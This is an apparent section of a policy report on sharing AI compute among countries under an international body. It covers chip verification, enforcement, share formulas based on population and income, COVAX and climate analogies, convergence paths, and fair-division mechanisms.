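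There is also good reason to doubt that efficiency on benchmarks carries over to everyday use. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected some 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,200 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points, or roughly half, each year. That estimate is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changed it by 0.49 log points.

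Zhu's most important finding for quotas is that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models use so many more tokens. A country could do much more with its quota every year if it kept using the models of 2026, but it might complete no more tasks than before if it always switched to the newest ones. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, also found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Kenya's quota could easily seem smaller each year even as it did more, because demand would have grown faster still.

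Better methods would also make every quota more useful for training. If they keep making training three times as efficient each year, Kenya, with a sixteenth of Colossus 2's compute, could match what Colossus 2 can train today after

ln 16 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

without receiving a single extra chip. The IOCCR would therefore need to watch the quotas more closely each year.

### Checking who has what

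To verify holdings, inspectors have to know which chips exist, where they are and how they are being used. A chip registry would record every chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. Governments would declare their data centres, and inspectors would compare each declaration with what they found on site.

MSADS draws on the Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty proposed by the researcher Haydn Belfield that would give each chip a unique identifier and built-in security features. Countries would get access to the best chips only if they accepted inspections and controls on large training runs. The incentive to join would be strong for a country that has to import its chips, but weaker for China, which is learning to make its own.

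Koopmanschap and Barten compared the technical measures in eight proposals. They think it is feasible to monitor declared sites with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of some declared work. Engineers still have to finish parts of this, and it is unclear whether outside measurements can cover every chip that lacks built-in security. Tracking new chips also looks feasible for now because few companies can make them. Three firms produce the fast memory the chips need, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

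The weakest part of measuring compute is finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of individual sites, which covers only large ones, accounts for just 15% of the chips. A quota by country depends on where chips are, which is harder to establish than who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection becomes much less reliable below that size. That threshold comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

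Under a treaty against superintelligence, missing a small site may be tolerable as long as dangerous training needs a large one, but quotas need more precise accounting. An error of 10,000 H100-equivalents is 0.6% of India's quota in the example above, 14% of Kenya's and twelve times Luxembourg's. Inspectors could be confident that India was roughly within its limit but could hardly tell whether Luxembourg was. The system would probably have to ignore small discrepancies or exempt the smallest countries from a strict count.

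Quotas also lose a safeguard that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on. They would have inspectors switch off a site if monitoring leaves doubts about it, and factories could stop making chips if tracking fails. Both measures are acceptable under an agreement meant to prevent something, but a quota is meant to let countries use AI, so each shutdown would take away computing power that the system had promised them.

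All of this becomes easier if the IOCCR holds most of the chips itself, since it could read each country's use from its own logs. Inspectors would then only need to look for chips outside the system. However, Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not sovereignty, penalties or how the United States and China would check each other.

### Penalties and the power of the host

The IOCCR would punish a minor violation by cutting off a country's access to the most advanced models. For a more serious violation, the country would lose access to all advanced models, and in the most serious cases it would also lose general computing power. MSADS does not specify how large the cut in computing power would be, how long it would last, or whether other members would get the lost share. Heavier penalties would need a larger vote, which probably favours countries with many allies.

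These penalties would work well against Kenya if its quota consisted of hours on machines in another country. The IOCCR could impose them by changing a setting, and Kenyan hospitals and schools would notice within minutes. The government would have strong reason to obey, but most of the harm from a penalty would fall on citizens who may not have known about the violation.

Access restrictions would work much less well against the country that hosts the machines. MSADS would begin with the largest existing training centres, and the five largest that Epoch AI lists by compute are all in the United States. American police could enter those buildings, American courts could give orders to the staff, and American utilities supply much of the power. Colossus 2 also depends on gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. If the United States took over the sites, the IOCCR could suspend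 its account, but the United States would still have the chips. MSADS acknowledges that access restrictions become irrelevant once a defecting state keeps the hardware.

The remaining means of enforcement are remote off-switches and, as a last resort, missiles. Suppose the whole pool of 10 million H100-equivalents is in the United States and the US government seizes it. Kenya loses its quota of 69,500. If enough members then vote to switch the chips off, the United States can't use them either, but Kenya doesn't get its quota back. The threat may deter an open seizure, but it is much less credible against smaller abuses, such as using a long safety review as a pretext to delay one country's work, because few members would give up their own quotas over another country's delay.

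Spreading the sites over several countries, as Plan A would, limits how much any one host could take. But each additional site must be guarded and inspected, which is why MSADS proposes so few.

Kenya could avoid the problem by keeping its share at home. No foreign government could then simply disconnect its 69,500 H100-equivalents, unless the chips had off-switches. But the IOCCR would find it harder to see how Kenya used them, and Kenya would have less incentive to obey. Kenya would still depend on foreign suppliers for new chips and on the IOCCR for new models. If the American government seized sites in the United States, it would have less to fear from being cut off, because Nvidia and most of the leading AI companies are American.

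## Setting shares by population and need

MSADS would divide compute by population and need, and need is much harder to measure than population. The population rule takes one line:

target share = country's population ÷ population of all members

By population alone, a country with 2% of the members' combined population gets 2% of the pool. Need can be added as a weight, so that each person in a needy country counts as more than one. Nobody has published such a weight for compute, so the formula below is an illustration that uses income per person to measure need.

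### A formula for four blocs

need weight = (world average income ÷ country's income)ᵇ

target share = (population × need weight) ÷ (sum of population × need weight for all countries)

The exponent *b* sets how strongly need counts. If *b* is 0, every weight is 1 and only population matters. If *b* is 0.5, the weight is a square root, so a country with a quarter of the world's average income has a weight of 2. Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to one.

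The table uses round figures for population and for income at market exchange rates, which give a world average income of about $13,200.

| | People | Income per person | Present share of compute | Target share, *b* = 0 | Target share, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | $85,000 | 72% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| China | 1.4 billion | $13,000 | 10% | 17.1% | 14.1% |
| European Union | 450 million | $43,000 | 5% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
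| All other countries | 6.0 billion | $7,000 | 13% | 73.3% | 82.1% |

For the United States, the weight at *b* = 0.5 is √(13,200 ÷ 85,000), or about 0.39, so 340 million Americans count as 134 million people. The four blocs together count as about 10 billion, and 134 million is 1.3% of that.

A pure population rule would give China little extra compute. China would get 17% of the world's compute, compared with 15% now by an older estimate and 10% by a newer one. The rule would mainly move compute from the United States to the rest of the world. The United States would lose about 68 percentage points, and almost nine-tenths of that would go to the six billion people in the last row. Adding the need weight would reduce China's share to 14%, which may be less than it has now. China and the EU would therefore both want *b* near zero, while India would want it high.

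A negative *b* favours rich countries. When *b* is −1, each country's share of the pool equals its share of world income. Even then the United States would get only 27%, because its lead in compute is much larger than its lead in income.

The last row includes countries with very different incomes. If income is $36,000 per person in Japan and $1,000 in Chad, then at *b* = 0.5 one person in Chad counts for as much as six in Japan. The shares also depend on how incomes are compared. At market exchange rates the average American has about 31 times the income of the average Indian, but after adjusting for India's lower prices the ratio is closer to 8. At *b* = 0.5, the adjustment cuts an Indian's claim from 5.6 times an American's to 2.8 times. India would argue for market rates, with some justification, because it has to buy chips at world prices.

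### Which need to measure

GovAI distinguishes three reasons for sharing AI between countries, and they call for different measures. If the aim is economic growth in poor countries, income is the natural measure. If the aim is technological self-determination, the measure is whether a country has its own compute. If the aim is geopolitical, a share is used to secure a country's cooperation, which has little to do with need.

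Income is a practical measure because governments already track it and use it for many other purposes. A formula also avoids the abrupt change in treatment that a cut-off creates. GovAI uses the World Bank's definition of low- and middle-income countries, which in 2023 covered those with incomes of up to $14,005 per person. China was just under that limit, so the definition puts it in the same group as Chad.

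Income could affect the price of a share instead of its size. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, asks them to pay part of the cost and raises that part as their economies grow. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio, proposes the same for compute. Under a quota, Japan and Chad could have equal shares per person, with Japan paying the full cost and Chad almost nothing.

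Measuring need by lack of compute instead of income would give quite different results. According to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), ITS Rio's director, Fabro Steibel, told a panel in June 2025 that Brazil had 0.2% of the world's computing power. Brazil has about 2.6% of the world's people. If the weight is the square root of the ratio of population share to compute share, Brazil's is 3.6. Its income weight is only 1.15, based on an income of roughly $10,000 per person.

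A country with no AI chips would have an infinite weight, so negotiators would have to set a cap, which would determine the shares of the poorest countries. Malaysia would have the opposite problem, because its one huge data centre would make it look well supplied. The measure would also reward governments for hiding small data centres, which inspectors are bad at finding, and penalise those that built them openly.

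Disease burden depends on how it is counted, though it sounds more objective. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, one proposal would have shared them by each country's number of health workers, people over 65 and people with other illnesses. Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020), in *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*, objected that poor countries have fewer old people and fewer health workers, so the proposal would give less to those already worst off. They preferred to count years of life lost, measured against the lowest death rates in the world at each age, which gives more weight to early deaths. Their measure favours countries like Nigeria, while the earlier proposal favours countries like Japan.

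Doctors can estimate the benefit of a vaccine dose, but nobody knows how many years of life a thousand chip-hours would save in Nigeria. Even people who run computing centres struggle with the easier question of how computing time relates to scientific results. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), on how research facilities divide machine time, quotes a director who found results "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used".

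Allocating compute by ability to use it would mostly favour the countries that the other measures count as least needy. Jason Slater of the UN's industrial development agency told the same June 2025 panel that nearly three billion people are offline. Their governments could use only part of a large quota at first. Some health experts nevertheless regard capacity as a kind of need. In the survey behind *Which countries need COVID-19 vaccines the most?*, the ability to distribute vaccines and provide care was among the most important factors. Capacity to use AI would be difficult to measure. Prabhakar and colleagues decline to combine estimates of countries' AI workforces into one ranking because sources define AI jobs differently.

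Income is probably the best of these measures, mainly because it is hard to fake and roughly tracks need. A country's ability to use compute seems more useful for deciding how much help it needs with electricity, internet access and training than for setting its share. If shares were based on ability, some countries would get little compute because they had little to begin with.

### What makes a claim strong

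*Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026) starts from a widely held idea of fairness, that a scarce resource should satisfy people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. Almost everyone could accept this for AI compute too, but they would still disagree about what makes a claim strong.

The case for equal shares per person is that nobody chooses where to be born, so a student in Lagos deserves no less AI than a student in Los Angeles. But somebody designed the chips and paid for them, and being born doesn't obviously give anyone a claim to what others have built. MSADS suggests an answer without stating it. Under the IOCCR, every country would give up the right to build its own frontier AI, including countries that might have done so later. Nigeria could reasonably ask for something in return on behalf of all 200 million of its people, since the ban would bind each of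 them.

The argument for giving priority to the worst off is that the same amount of help matters more to people who have less. An AI system that answers medical questions is more useful in a district with one doctor than in central Boston. But the worst off may benefit least from compute. A clinic with no electricity would benefit more from a generator or money than from a share of a data centre in Tennessee. Emanuel and colleagues made a similar concession about vaccines, noting that development aid might be a better remedy for some of the pandemic's economic damage.

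Rich countries would give up less under a guaranteed minimum. The UN's advisory body on AI, whose report ITS Rio summarises, proposed a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Suppose the IOCCR divided a fifth of a pool of 20 million H100-equivalents equally among the world's people and left the rest with its present holders. Every country would have at least one H100-equivalent per 2,000 people. The share of the six billion people in the table's last row would rise from 13% to 25%, and the United States would keep 58%. Leaving present holders with most of their compute may be why a minimum is politically attractive, but it also leaves most of the inequality in place. The right level would also be hard to set, since a minimum that was generous in 2026 might be useless by 2030 if newer models needed far more compute for each task.

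Compute is hard to divide by contribution because the chips are a joint product. Nobody can make the most advanced ones without Dutch machines, nearly all of them pass through Taiwan, and people all over the world wrote the text that models learn from. If each country got credit for everything the pool would lose without it, the credits would add up to far more than 100%. A contribution rule might also give Taiwan, with 23 million people, a larger share than India. Supporters of such a rule can point to the money and skill that American companies have put into compute, and can argue that the pool will stop growing if investors get nothing back.

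Grandfathering, or setting shares by what each party already holds or uses, protects people who have come to depend on compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal to limit companies' AI computation through tradable allowances, makes an argument of this kind. It would be unfair, the paper contends, to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a small company such as Harvey AI. (The paper would adjust allowances with a benchmark of energy efficiency, so it does not simply copy past use.)

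When applied to countries, that argument helps the United States less than it first appears. By June 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, well over the American population, so much of the use that deserves protection takes place abroad, even if the chips are in the United States. Grandfathering by location also rewards countries for starting early, and early leads can last a long time. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) found that the top 5% of countries held 58% of the capacity of the world's listed supercomputers in 1993 and 65% in 2023, although many more countries had joined the list by then. Grandfathering is easier to justify as a starting point from which shares move towards their targets.

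### COVAX: equal percentages first, need later

The closest thing to a trial of these ideas is COVAX, which was meant to share COVID-19 vaccines among countries of all incomes. It is only an analogy for compute, but its designers faced the same choice between population and need, and chose population first.

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) set out the rule in September 2020, before any vaccine was ready. Every participating country would first get doses for 3% of its people, and then further batches until it had enough for 20%. Three per cent was about the highest proportion of health workers in any country, so countries with a smaller proportion could give the spare doses to other people. If vaccines were still very scarce after the 20% stage, doses would go faster to countries with greater need, meaning those where the virus was a greater threat or whose people and health systems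 were more vulnerable. WHO argued that fixed percentages would encourage many governments to join, because each could be certain what it would receive.

Emanuel and colleagues thought that dividing vaccine by population confused equal concern with equal amounts. They pointed out that nobody sends HIV drugs to countries in proportion to population, because HIV is much more common in some than in others. Under their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, doses would have gone first to wherever each one would save the most years of life. In the second phase, poverty and lost national income would also have counted. In the third, countries with the fastest spread would have had priority, until every country had enough vaccine to stop transmission.

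*Covax must go beyond proportional allocation of covid vaccines* (Herzog, Norheim and colleagues, 2021) listed countries that the population rule favoured too much. New Zealand, with 25 deaths, would get as many doses per person as Brazil. The list also included Kenya and Senegal, so at that point in the pandemic a rule based on need would have moved vaccines from some poor countries to richer ones that the virus had hit harder. A compute quota based on a specific harm, such as disease or job losses from automation, could likewise move computing power from some poor countries to richer ones where that harm is greater.

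The reply was that allocating doses by need is better in principle but would have worked worse in practice. Sharma, Kawa and Gomber (2022), in *WHO's allocation framework for COVAX*, concluded that, given political realities, equal distribution by population was likely to prevent more deaths. WHO's chief scientist had warned that with a very idealistic model "you may be left with nothing". Herzog and colleagues didn't think the population rule would attract rich countries either, because doses for 20% of the population were too few to end an epidemic and rich countries could buy more directly from manufacturers. A rich country might even prefer a rule based on need, which would work like insurance against a bad outbreak.

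There is some evidence for this reply. Experts interviewed for *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* thought the 20% rule had helped persuade countries to join, including some that paid for their own vaccines. But this defence does not apply well to compute. Equal percentages offered rich countries a guaranteed supply of vaccines they didn't yet have, whereas a population quota would take away most of the compute the United States already has. That makes it hardly a modest alternative to an idealistic scheme. It might still attract India or Nigeria, because their gains would be large and predictable.

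COVAX delivered far fewer vaccine doses than planned when they were most needed. An independent evaluation, *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), found that it had supplied just under 1 billion doses by the end of 2021, against a target of 2 billion. The poorer participants, whose doses donors paid for, came closer to their target, receiving 833 million of a planned 950 million, but most of those doses arrived late in the year.

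| | Planned for the end of 2021 | Delivered by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 2 billion doses | just under 1 billion |
| Poorer participants | 950 million doses | 833 million |

Most of the shortfall arose because COVAX could not buy enough doses, not because of its allocation rule. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and the United Kingdom alone had ordered more than five doses per person. COVAX had also planned to get 64% of its doses for the first five months of 2021 from one Indian manufacturer, and in April India stopped vaccine exports. An IOCCR with most of the world's chips would be in a much stronger position than COVAX, but one with only the chips that the United States could spare would have much the same problem.

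The population rule did make things worse in one respect, because until September 2021 it ignored vaccines from other sources. COVAX allocated 270,000 doses to the United Kingdom for April to June 2021, although about a fifth of the country's people had already had a first dose by February. By June 60% had received one, while in many poor countries the share was still below 10% at the end of the year. In September COVAX began to favour countries with low coverage, though some of its staff had worried about appearing to punish governments that had found their own vaccines. A compute quota would raise the same issue if members kept private chips outside the pool. Counting those chips towards a country's share would discourage countries from building more, but ignoring them would give the United States a share of the pool on top of everything it had kept.

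The phase based on need came too late to test the approach well, because by 2022 there were more vaccines than countries wanted. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) also found that poor forecasts of demand, and of what countries could absorb, had hindered this phase. Gavi (2023) reported that by the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses and prevented an estimated 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. Two-dose coverage in those countries was 57%, compared with 67% worldwide.

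WHO could allocate vaccines by population first and need later because demand for vaccines levels off once people have had their doses. Demand for compute shows no sign of levelling off, so if need were considered only after every country had enough, it might never be considered. A compute quota would therefore have to be based on both population and need from the start, as in the formula above.

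### Whether the share belongs to states or to people

A quota based on population makes sense only if the claims to computing power belong to people and governments hold the shares for them. If states had claims simply as states, Tuvalu's would be as strong as India's, and each of the UN's 193 members would get about 0.5% of the pool.

Counting a country's residents seems fairer than counting its citizens, provided the residents can use the compute. About nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. If the formula counted only citizens, the Emirates would get about a tenth as much compute, and its foreign workers would count towards the quotas of India, Pakistan and other countries whose services they may rarely use.

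COVAX left distribution within countries to their governments. WHO recommended who should be vaccinated first but recognised each country's right to decide how to use vaccines on its territory. In their evaluation, Cooper and colleagues found that distribution within countries appeared broadly fair in 2021, with high-risk groups first and little difference between men and women in most countries. RTI International, whose evaluation also covered later years, considered it unclear whether distribution was fair.

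If a government keeps vaccines for a ruling elite, Emanuel and colleagues would make later deliveries depend on reasonably fair distribution, but only in extreme cases, because a country's citizens suffer most when deliveries stop. They also opposed using vaccines to punish unrelated injustices, so they thought an authoritarian government that distributed its doses well should get its full share.

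Another option is to bypass the government. COVAX set aside up to 5% of its doses for aid organisations to deliver to refugees and others whom governments might not reach. Five percent of the final total would have been about 100 million doses, but only 2.5 million went out this way. Gavi described delivery outside government channels as "incredibly difficult".

Bypassing a government might be easier with AI. The IOCCR could give accounts directly to hospitals, universities or individuals, and people with slow connections could use them through a messaging app. If a government withheld its quota, the IOCCR could move part of it to these accounts, so the compute would still go to the same population. However, the government could block the service, and people without internet access would get nothing.

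Officials can also do more harm by withholding compute than by withholding vaccines. Keeping vaccines for themselves leaves other people unprotected, but they can use compute to read their citizens' messages and track their movements, and a population formula would give them more compute for this if they had more citizens. The argument against cutting a country's share mostly no longer applies in that case, because the citizens were getting no benefit from the compute. The monitors that MSADS proposes would have to distinguish such a government from one that was merely slow to connect its schools.

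## How shares would change over time

The word "dynamic" could cover three different changes. Shares could move once, over several years, from what countries hold now to their target shares. They could follow population and need as these change. Or idle chips could switch between countries within a day, for instance when schools close in Kenya while Brazil's are still open. Each would need its own rules. The move to target shares would probably cause the most conflict, since it takes the most from the United States.

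### From present holdings to target shares

A simple way to make the move is to take a weighted average of the two shares and shift the weight over time:

share(t) = (1 − c(t)) × present share + c(t) × target share

Every country keeps its current share when c is 0 and reaches its target share when c is 1. The convergence path is the schedule by which c rises.

The formula comes from climate policy. In the early 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a London think tank, devised a plan called Contraction and Convergence. Total emissions would shrink to a safe level, and national allowances would start in proportion to current emissions and become equal per person by an agreed date. Raupach and Davis (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, use a simpler version. They divide one fixed carbon budget, so their weight doesn't change over time. They found that blending shares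 based on present emissions with shares based on population was more viable than using either alone. Sharing by present emissions would leave developing countries little room to grow, but sharing by population would require North America to cut its emissions by over 15% a year to keep warming to 2°C.

Carbon is only an analogy, and not an encouraging one, because no global climate treaty has adopted the carbon plan. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target. But carbon allowances were harder to divide in one respect, because the total had to shrink and rich countries were bound to lose in absolute terms. Total compute is growing very fast, so a rich country's share could fall while the amount it has still grows.

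Suppose the American share falls by 7.08 percentage points a year for ten years, from 75% (the older estimate) to 4.2%, the country's share of the world's population. The table starts from a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents and shows how much compute the United States would have if that total tripled every year, grew 2.5-fold or stayed the same.

| Year | US share | Total triples each year | Total grows 2.5-fold each year | Total frozen |
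|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 15 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| 1 | 67.9% | 41 million | 34 million | 13.6 million |
| 5 | 39.6% | 1.9 billion | 770 million | 7.9 million |
| 8 | 18.4% | 24 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.7 million |
| 9 | 11.3% | 44 billion | 8.6 billion | 2.3 million |
| 10 | 4.2% | 50 billion | 8.0 billion | 0.84 million |

If total compute triples, American compute never falls. If the total grows 2.5-fold, American compute falls only in the last year, by 7%. If the total is frozen, the United States loses 94% of its compute.

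To avoid any fall, the world total would have to grow at least 2.7-fold in the final year (11.28 ÷ 4.2). Epoch AI's figure for the latest year was slightly lower, at 2.6-fold, against a long-run average of 3.3-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 figure at roughly sixfold. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. If the 2.5-fold growth continues, the world total will soon grow at about the same rate, because new chips will far outnumber old ones.

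However, computing power is unlikely to triple every year for ten years. That would give the world 1.2 trillion H100-equivalents, or 144 per person. At early 2026 efficiency, running them would take about 40 times as much energy as humanity now uses for everything. Chips will become more efficient, but probably not by enough, so growth is likely to slow during the decade. A straight-line reduction suits slowing growth poorly because it cuts the American quota by the largest proportion in the last year, when growth is least certain.

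Cutting the American share by a quarter each year would also take it from 75% to 4.2% in ten years, and the United States would not lose compute in absolute terms as long as the world total grew by at least a third each year. But the United States would have to give up 19 percentage points in the first year. If the world total grew 2.5-fold that year, American compute would still nearly double, but the government might find such a large drop in share hard to defend.

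Politicians may well prefer shares to change slowly at first and faster later. *Convergence formula*, a guide to an interactive emissions model, includes a curve like this. With its default setting, the United States would still have 71% after five years. Its present leaders would sign the agreement but leave nearly all of it for their successors to carry out, which makes it more likely that somebody would abandon it.

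Another option is to leave existing chips where they are and divide only new ones by population. If total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the American share would fall to 33% after one year and 16% after two, much faster than with the straight line. No country would have to give up chips, but American companies, which now buy most of the world's new AI chips, could add only about 8% to their country's compute in the first year.

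### Redistribution during a pause

Growth makes redistribution much easier, so a pause in AI development could make it much harder. If members of the IOCCR voted for a pause that also stopped the production of chips, the population rule would require the United States to hand over 14.2 million of its 15 million H100-equivalents. Dividing only new chips would redistribute nothing, because none would be made. Yet poor countries would then have the strongest reason to insist on a larger share, since they could no longer hope to catch up by building.

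During a pause, states could ban the training of more capable models and still make chips to run existing ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some evidence that a hardware freeze would be a poor way to stop progress. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each. A limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of them. The estimates leave out failed experiments, and the hardware used to develop new methods has roughly doubled each year, so limits may matter more in future. Still, a pause would have to restrict research directly, and it could then allow more chip production.

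The argument against allowing more chips is that they would make a breach of the ban more dangerous. A government that had used its growing quota to run hospitals could switch the same machines to forbidden research. States frightened enough to agree to a pause might not accept that risk.

Better methods would soften the effect of a hardware freeze. If they let each chip do three times as much every year, the United States could do as much work with its shrinking quota as the tripling column of the table shows, and that amount would never fall. But a pause that also stopped research on methods would remove this benefit. The worst time to redistribute compute is therefore during a complete halt, and negotiators who expect one would do better to agree on shares beforehand.

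### Why growth does not settle the question of power

If the world's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the United States would finish the ten years with more than 500 times the compute it started with. That would be a huge gain for American hospitals however much China had, but it might look like a defeat to the American military. If China's share rose in a straight line from 10% to 17.1%, China would overtake the United States during the ninth year and finish with four times as much compute. Neither the timing nor the final ratio depends on how fast the world total grows, because growth multiplies both countries' compute equally.

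Both views are reasonable. Compute that runs tutoring or medical research helps its users regardless of what another country has. But if two states use AI to attack and defend computer networks, the side that can run four times as many agents has an advantage, even if both have far more than before. The relative loss matters less if quotas can be limited to civilian uses, and American officials would have to be confident that they can be before the ninth year.

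### Starting the clock again

In climate policy, paths that begin at present levels also reward countries for past inaction, and do so more with each update, as Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues argued in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (2025). Each time researchers redraw a path from current emissions, a country that has cut too little gets a new, easier starting point.

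The same could happen with compute. Suppose the United States ignores the schedule and still has a 75% share after five years. If negotiators then set a new ten-year schedule starting from that share, its share in year ten of the original schedule will be 39.6% instead of 4.2%. Measuring every later step against the original schedule would prevent this, because a country that fell behind would have to catch up.

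If negotiators announced a future starting date for measuring "present" shares, countries would rush to buy chips before then. On a straight ten-year path, each extra percentage point a country held on the starting date would raise its average share over the decade by half a point. A past date would remove this incentive, but it would penalise countries that have built a lot since then, such as the Gulf states.

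Robiou du Pont and colleagues would skip the transition. Their calculations set each country's allowance at its fair level from the start, and a country that can't cut its emissions that fast pays for cuts elsewhere. The United States, Canada and Australia would have allowances below zero before 2035. If compute were divided this way, the United States would be entitled to only 4.2% from the first day and would have to pay other countries to use more. No chips would need to move, but the payments would be enormous, and Congress would probably find them no easier to accept than a gradual loss of chips.

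### Keeping up with population and need

Once shares reached their targets, the targets themselves would keep moving. *Convergence formula* handles both changes with one rule, applied every year:

next share = this year's share + (target share − this year's share) ÷ years left

With ten years left, a country closes a tenth of the gap to its target share; with nine left, it closes a ninth of what remains. If the target doesn't change, this gives the straight line in the table. If the target changes, the next step is based on the new one.

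Population changes slowly enough that updating the figures every five years would lose little accuracy. Critics of per-person carbon allowances worried that the allowances would give governments no reason to restrain population growth, so the guide includes an option to freeze the population figures in an agreed year. The worry seems far-fetched for compute, since population growth is a much slower way to get compute than buying chips. A more realistic danger is that governments would inflate their census figures. Freezing the figures would also hurt fast-growing countries. If Nigeria's population grew by 25% while the world's grew by 10%, a frozen count would leave Nigeria with 12% less compute than an up-to-date one.

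Need can change much faster, and governments can misreport it more easily. With the square-root weight on income from the earlier example (*b* = 0.5), a country that understated its income by a fifth would raise its claim by 12%, and one that reported only half its income would raise it by 41%. Investors and lenders also use income figures, so a government that made its country look poor to get more compute might put them off, although some governments would accept that risk.

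Measuring need by lack of compute would create worse incentives. With the square-root weight used earlier for Brazil, a country that hid three-quarters of its chips would double its claim. If Brazil openly doubled its compute from 0.2% to 0.4% of a pool of 20 million H100-equivalents, adding 40,000, its need weight would drop from 3.6 to about 2.5. Its quota would then shrink by roughly 260,000, over six times what it had built, according to a rough calculation using the four blocs from the earlier table. That would strongly discourage governments from building compute. The IOCCR could avoid the problem by basing need on income, or at least by ignoring new domestic chips for a long period.

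If the IOCCR based updates on past use and cut the quotas of countries that had left theirs partly idle, governments would keep chips busy with unneeded work to protect next year's share. This would be easy, because a program multiplying random numbers occupies a chip as fully as one reading X-rays. Monitors could catch the most obvious cases, but they would struggle to judge whether a ministry needed to translate its archives at the end of the year. The rule would hurt poor countries most, because many would need years to connect clinics and schools before they could use a full quota.

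The length of the interval between updates affects all of these problems. Frequent updates respond faster to a crisis but give governments more occasions to manipulate the figures and make it harder to plan a service that needs steady capacity. Some mathematical evidence suggests that infrequent updates needn't be very unfair. *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* studies a resource shared by users who arrive one at a time, where taking anything back from earlier users counts as a disruption. With the best method, fairness declines only logarithmically with the longest stretch in which no disruption is allowed. Lengthening that stretch from 10 steps to 100 therefore reduces fairness about as much as lengthening it from 100 to 1,000. But countries wouldn't arrive steadily one by one, so this result is a reason for optimism more than a basis for choosing five years over two.

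### Lending idle chips

Countries would waste less compute if they could lend idle chips without giving up their future claim to them. Operators of shared computers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) describes the two rules that most such systems use.

The usual rule for sharing a single resource is max-min fairness. Each user gets an equal share or as much as they ask for, whichever is smaller, and whatever is left is divided among those who want more. Suppose Kenya, Peru and Nepal have equal claims to 90 chips, and this hour they want 10, 40 and 60. Kenya gets its 10 and leaves 20 of its 30 unused. Peru and Nepal get 10 more each, so both have 40. Nepal wouldn't get more by asking for 80. The same method works with unequal claims, so India could have a larger claim than Nepal.

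AI needs more than processing speed. Dominant resource fairness divides several resources at once, so it can account for memory, which H100-equivalents leave out. Under this rule, each user's share of the resource it uses most, as a fraction of the total, is equal. Suppose a facility has 120 units of processing and 120 of memory. Each Kenyan task takes one unit of processing and two of memory, and each Brazilian task takes two of processing and one of memory. If each country got half of everything, each could run 30 tasks. Under dominant resource fairness, Kenya gets 40 units of processing and 80 of memory, Brazil gets 80 of processing and 40 of memory, and each can run 40 tasks.

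Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2013), in *Dynamic Fair Division of Multiple Resources*, list four properties that a good rule should have:

- Everyone does at least as well as with a fixed, equal slice.
- Nobody would prefer someone else's allocation.
- Nobody gains by lying.
- Nothing useful goes to waste.

A 1995 theorem by Barberà and Jackson shows that, for a broad range of preferences, no rule can combine the equal-slice guarantee, honesty and the absence of waste. Dominant resource fairness achieves all four properties because it assumes that each user needs resources in fixed proportions. That is roughly true of a single program, but a country can change what it runs. Kenya, for example, could switch to a smaller model if memory were scarce.

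### Fairness over many rounds

The classic results also assume that everyone is present at the start and that their demands don't change. In *No Agent Left Behind*, Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2014) dropped the first assumption. They modelled users who arrive at different times, defined fairness for them, and built two mechanisms with proven guarantees. A quota system would face this problem whenever a country joined late. *Redividing the Cake* (2016) describes a principle of solidarity, which holds that if existing users must make sacrifices for a newcomer, all of them should contribute. A population formula does this automatically. If India, with 18% of the world's people, were the last country to join and brought no chips, every other member's quota would fall by 18%.

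When demand changes, a rule that is fair every hour can be unfair over a year. Suppose Nepal lends most of its chips every day until an earthquake, and then needs far more than its quota. Max-min fairness doesn't take past lending into account, so Nepal's claim after the earthquake is no stronger than any other country's. *Temporal Fair Division*, by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, studies when an allocation can be fair both on each day and over the whole period.

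Credit schemes known as karma would reward Nepal for letting other countries go first. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes a system in which users earn points when they give way and spend them when they take the resource, bidding more when their need is urgent. No official would have to judge whose need was greater, and countries would have a reason not to overstate theirs, at least for short-term loans. If Nepal called a routine job an emergency, it would have fewer points to bid after an earthquake.

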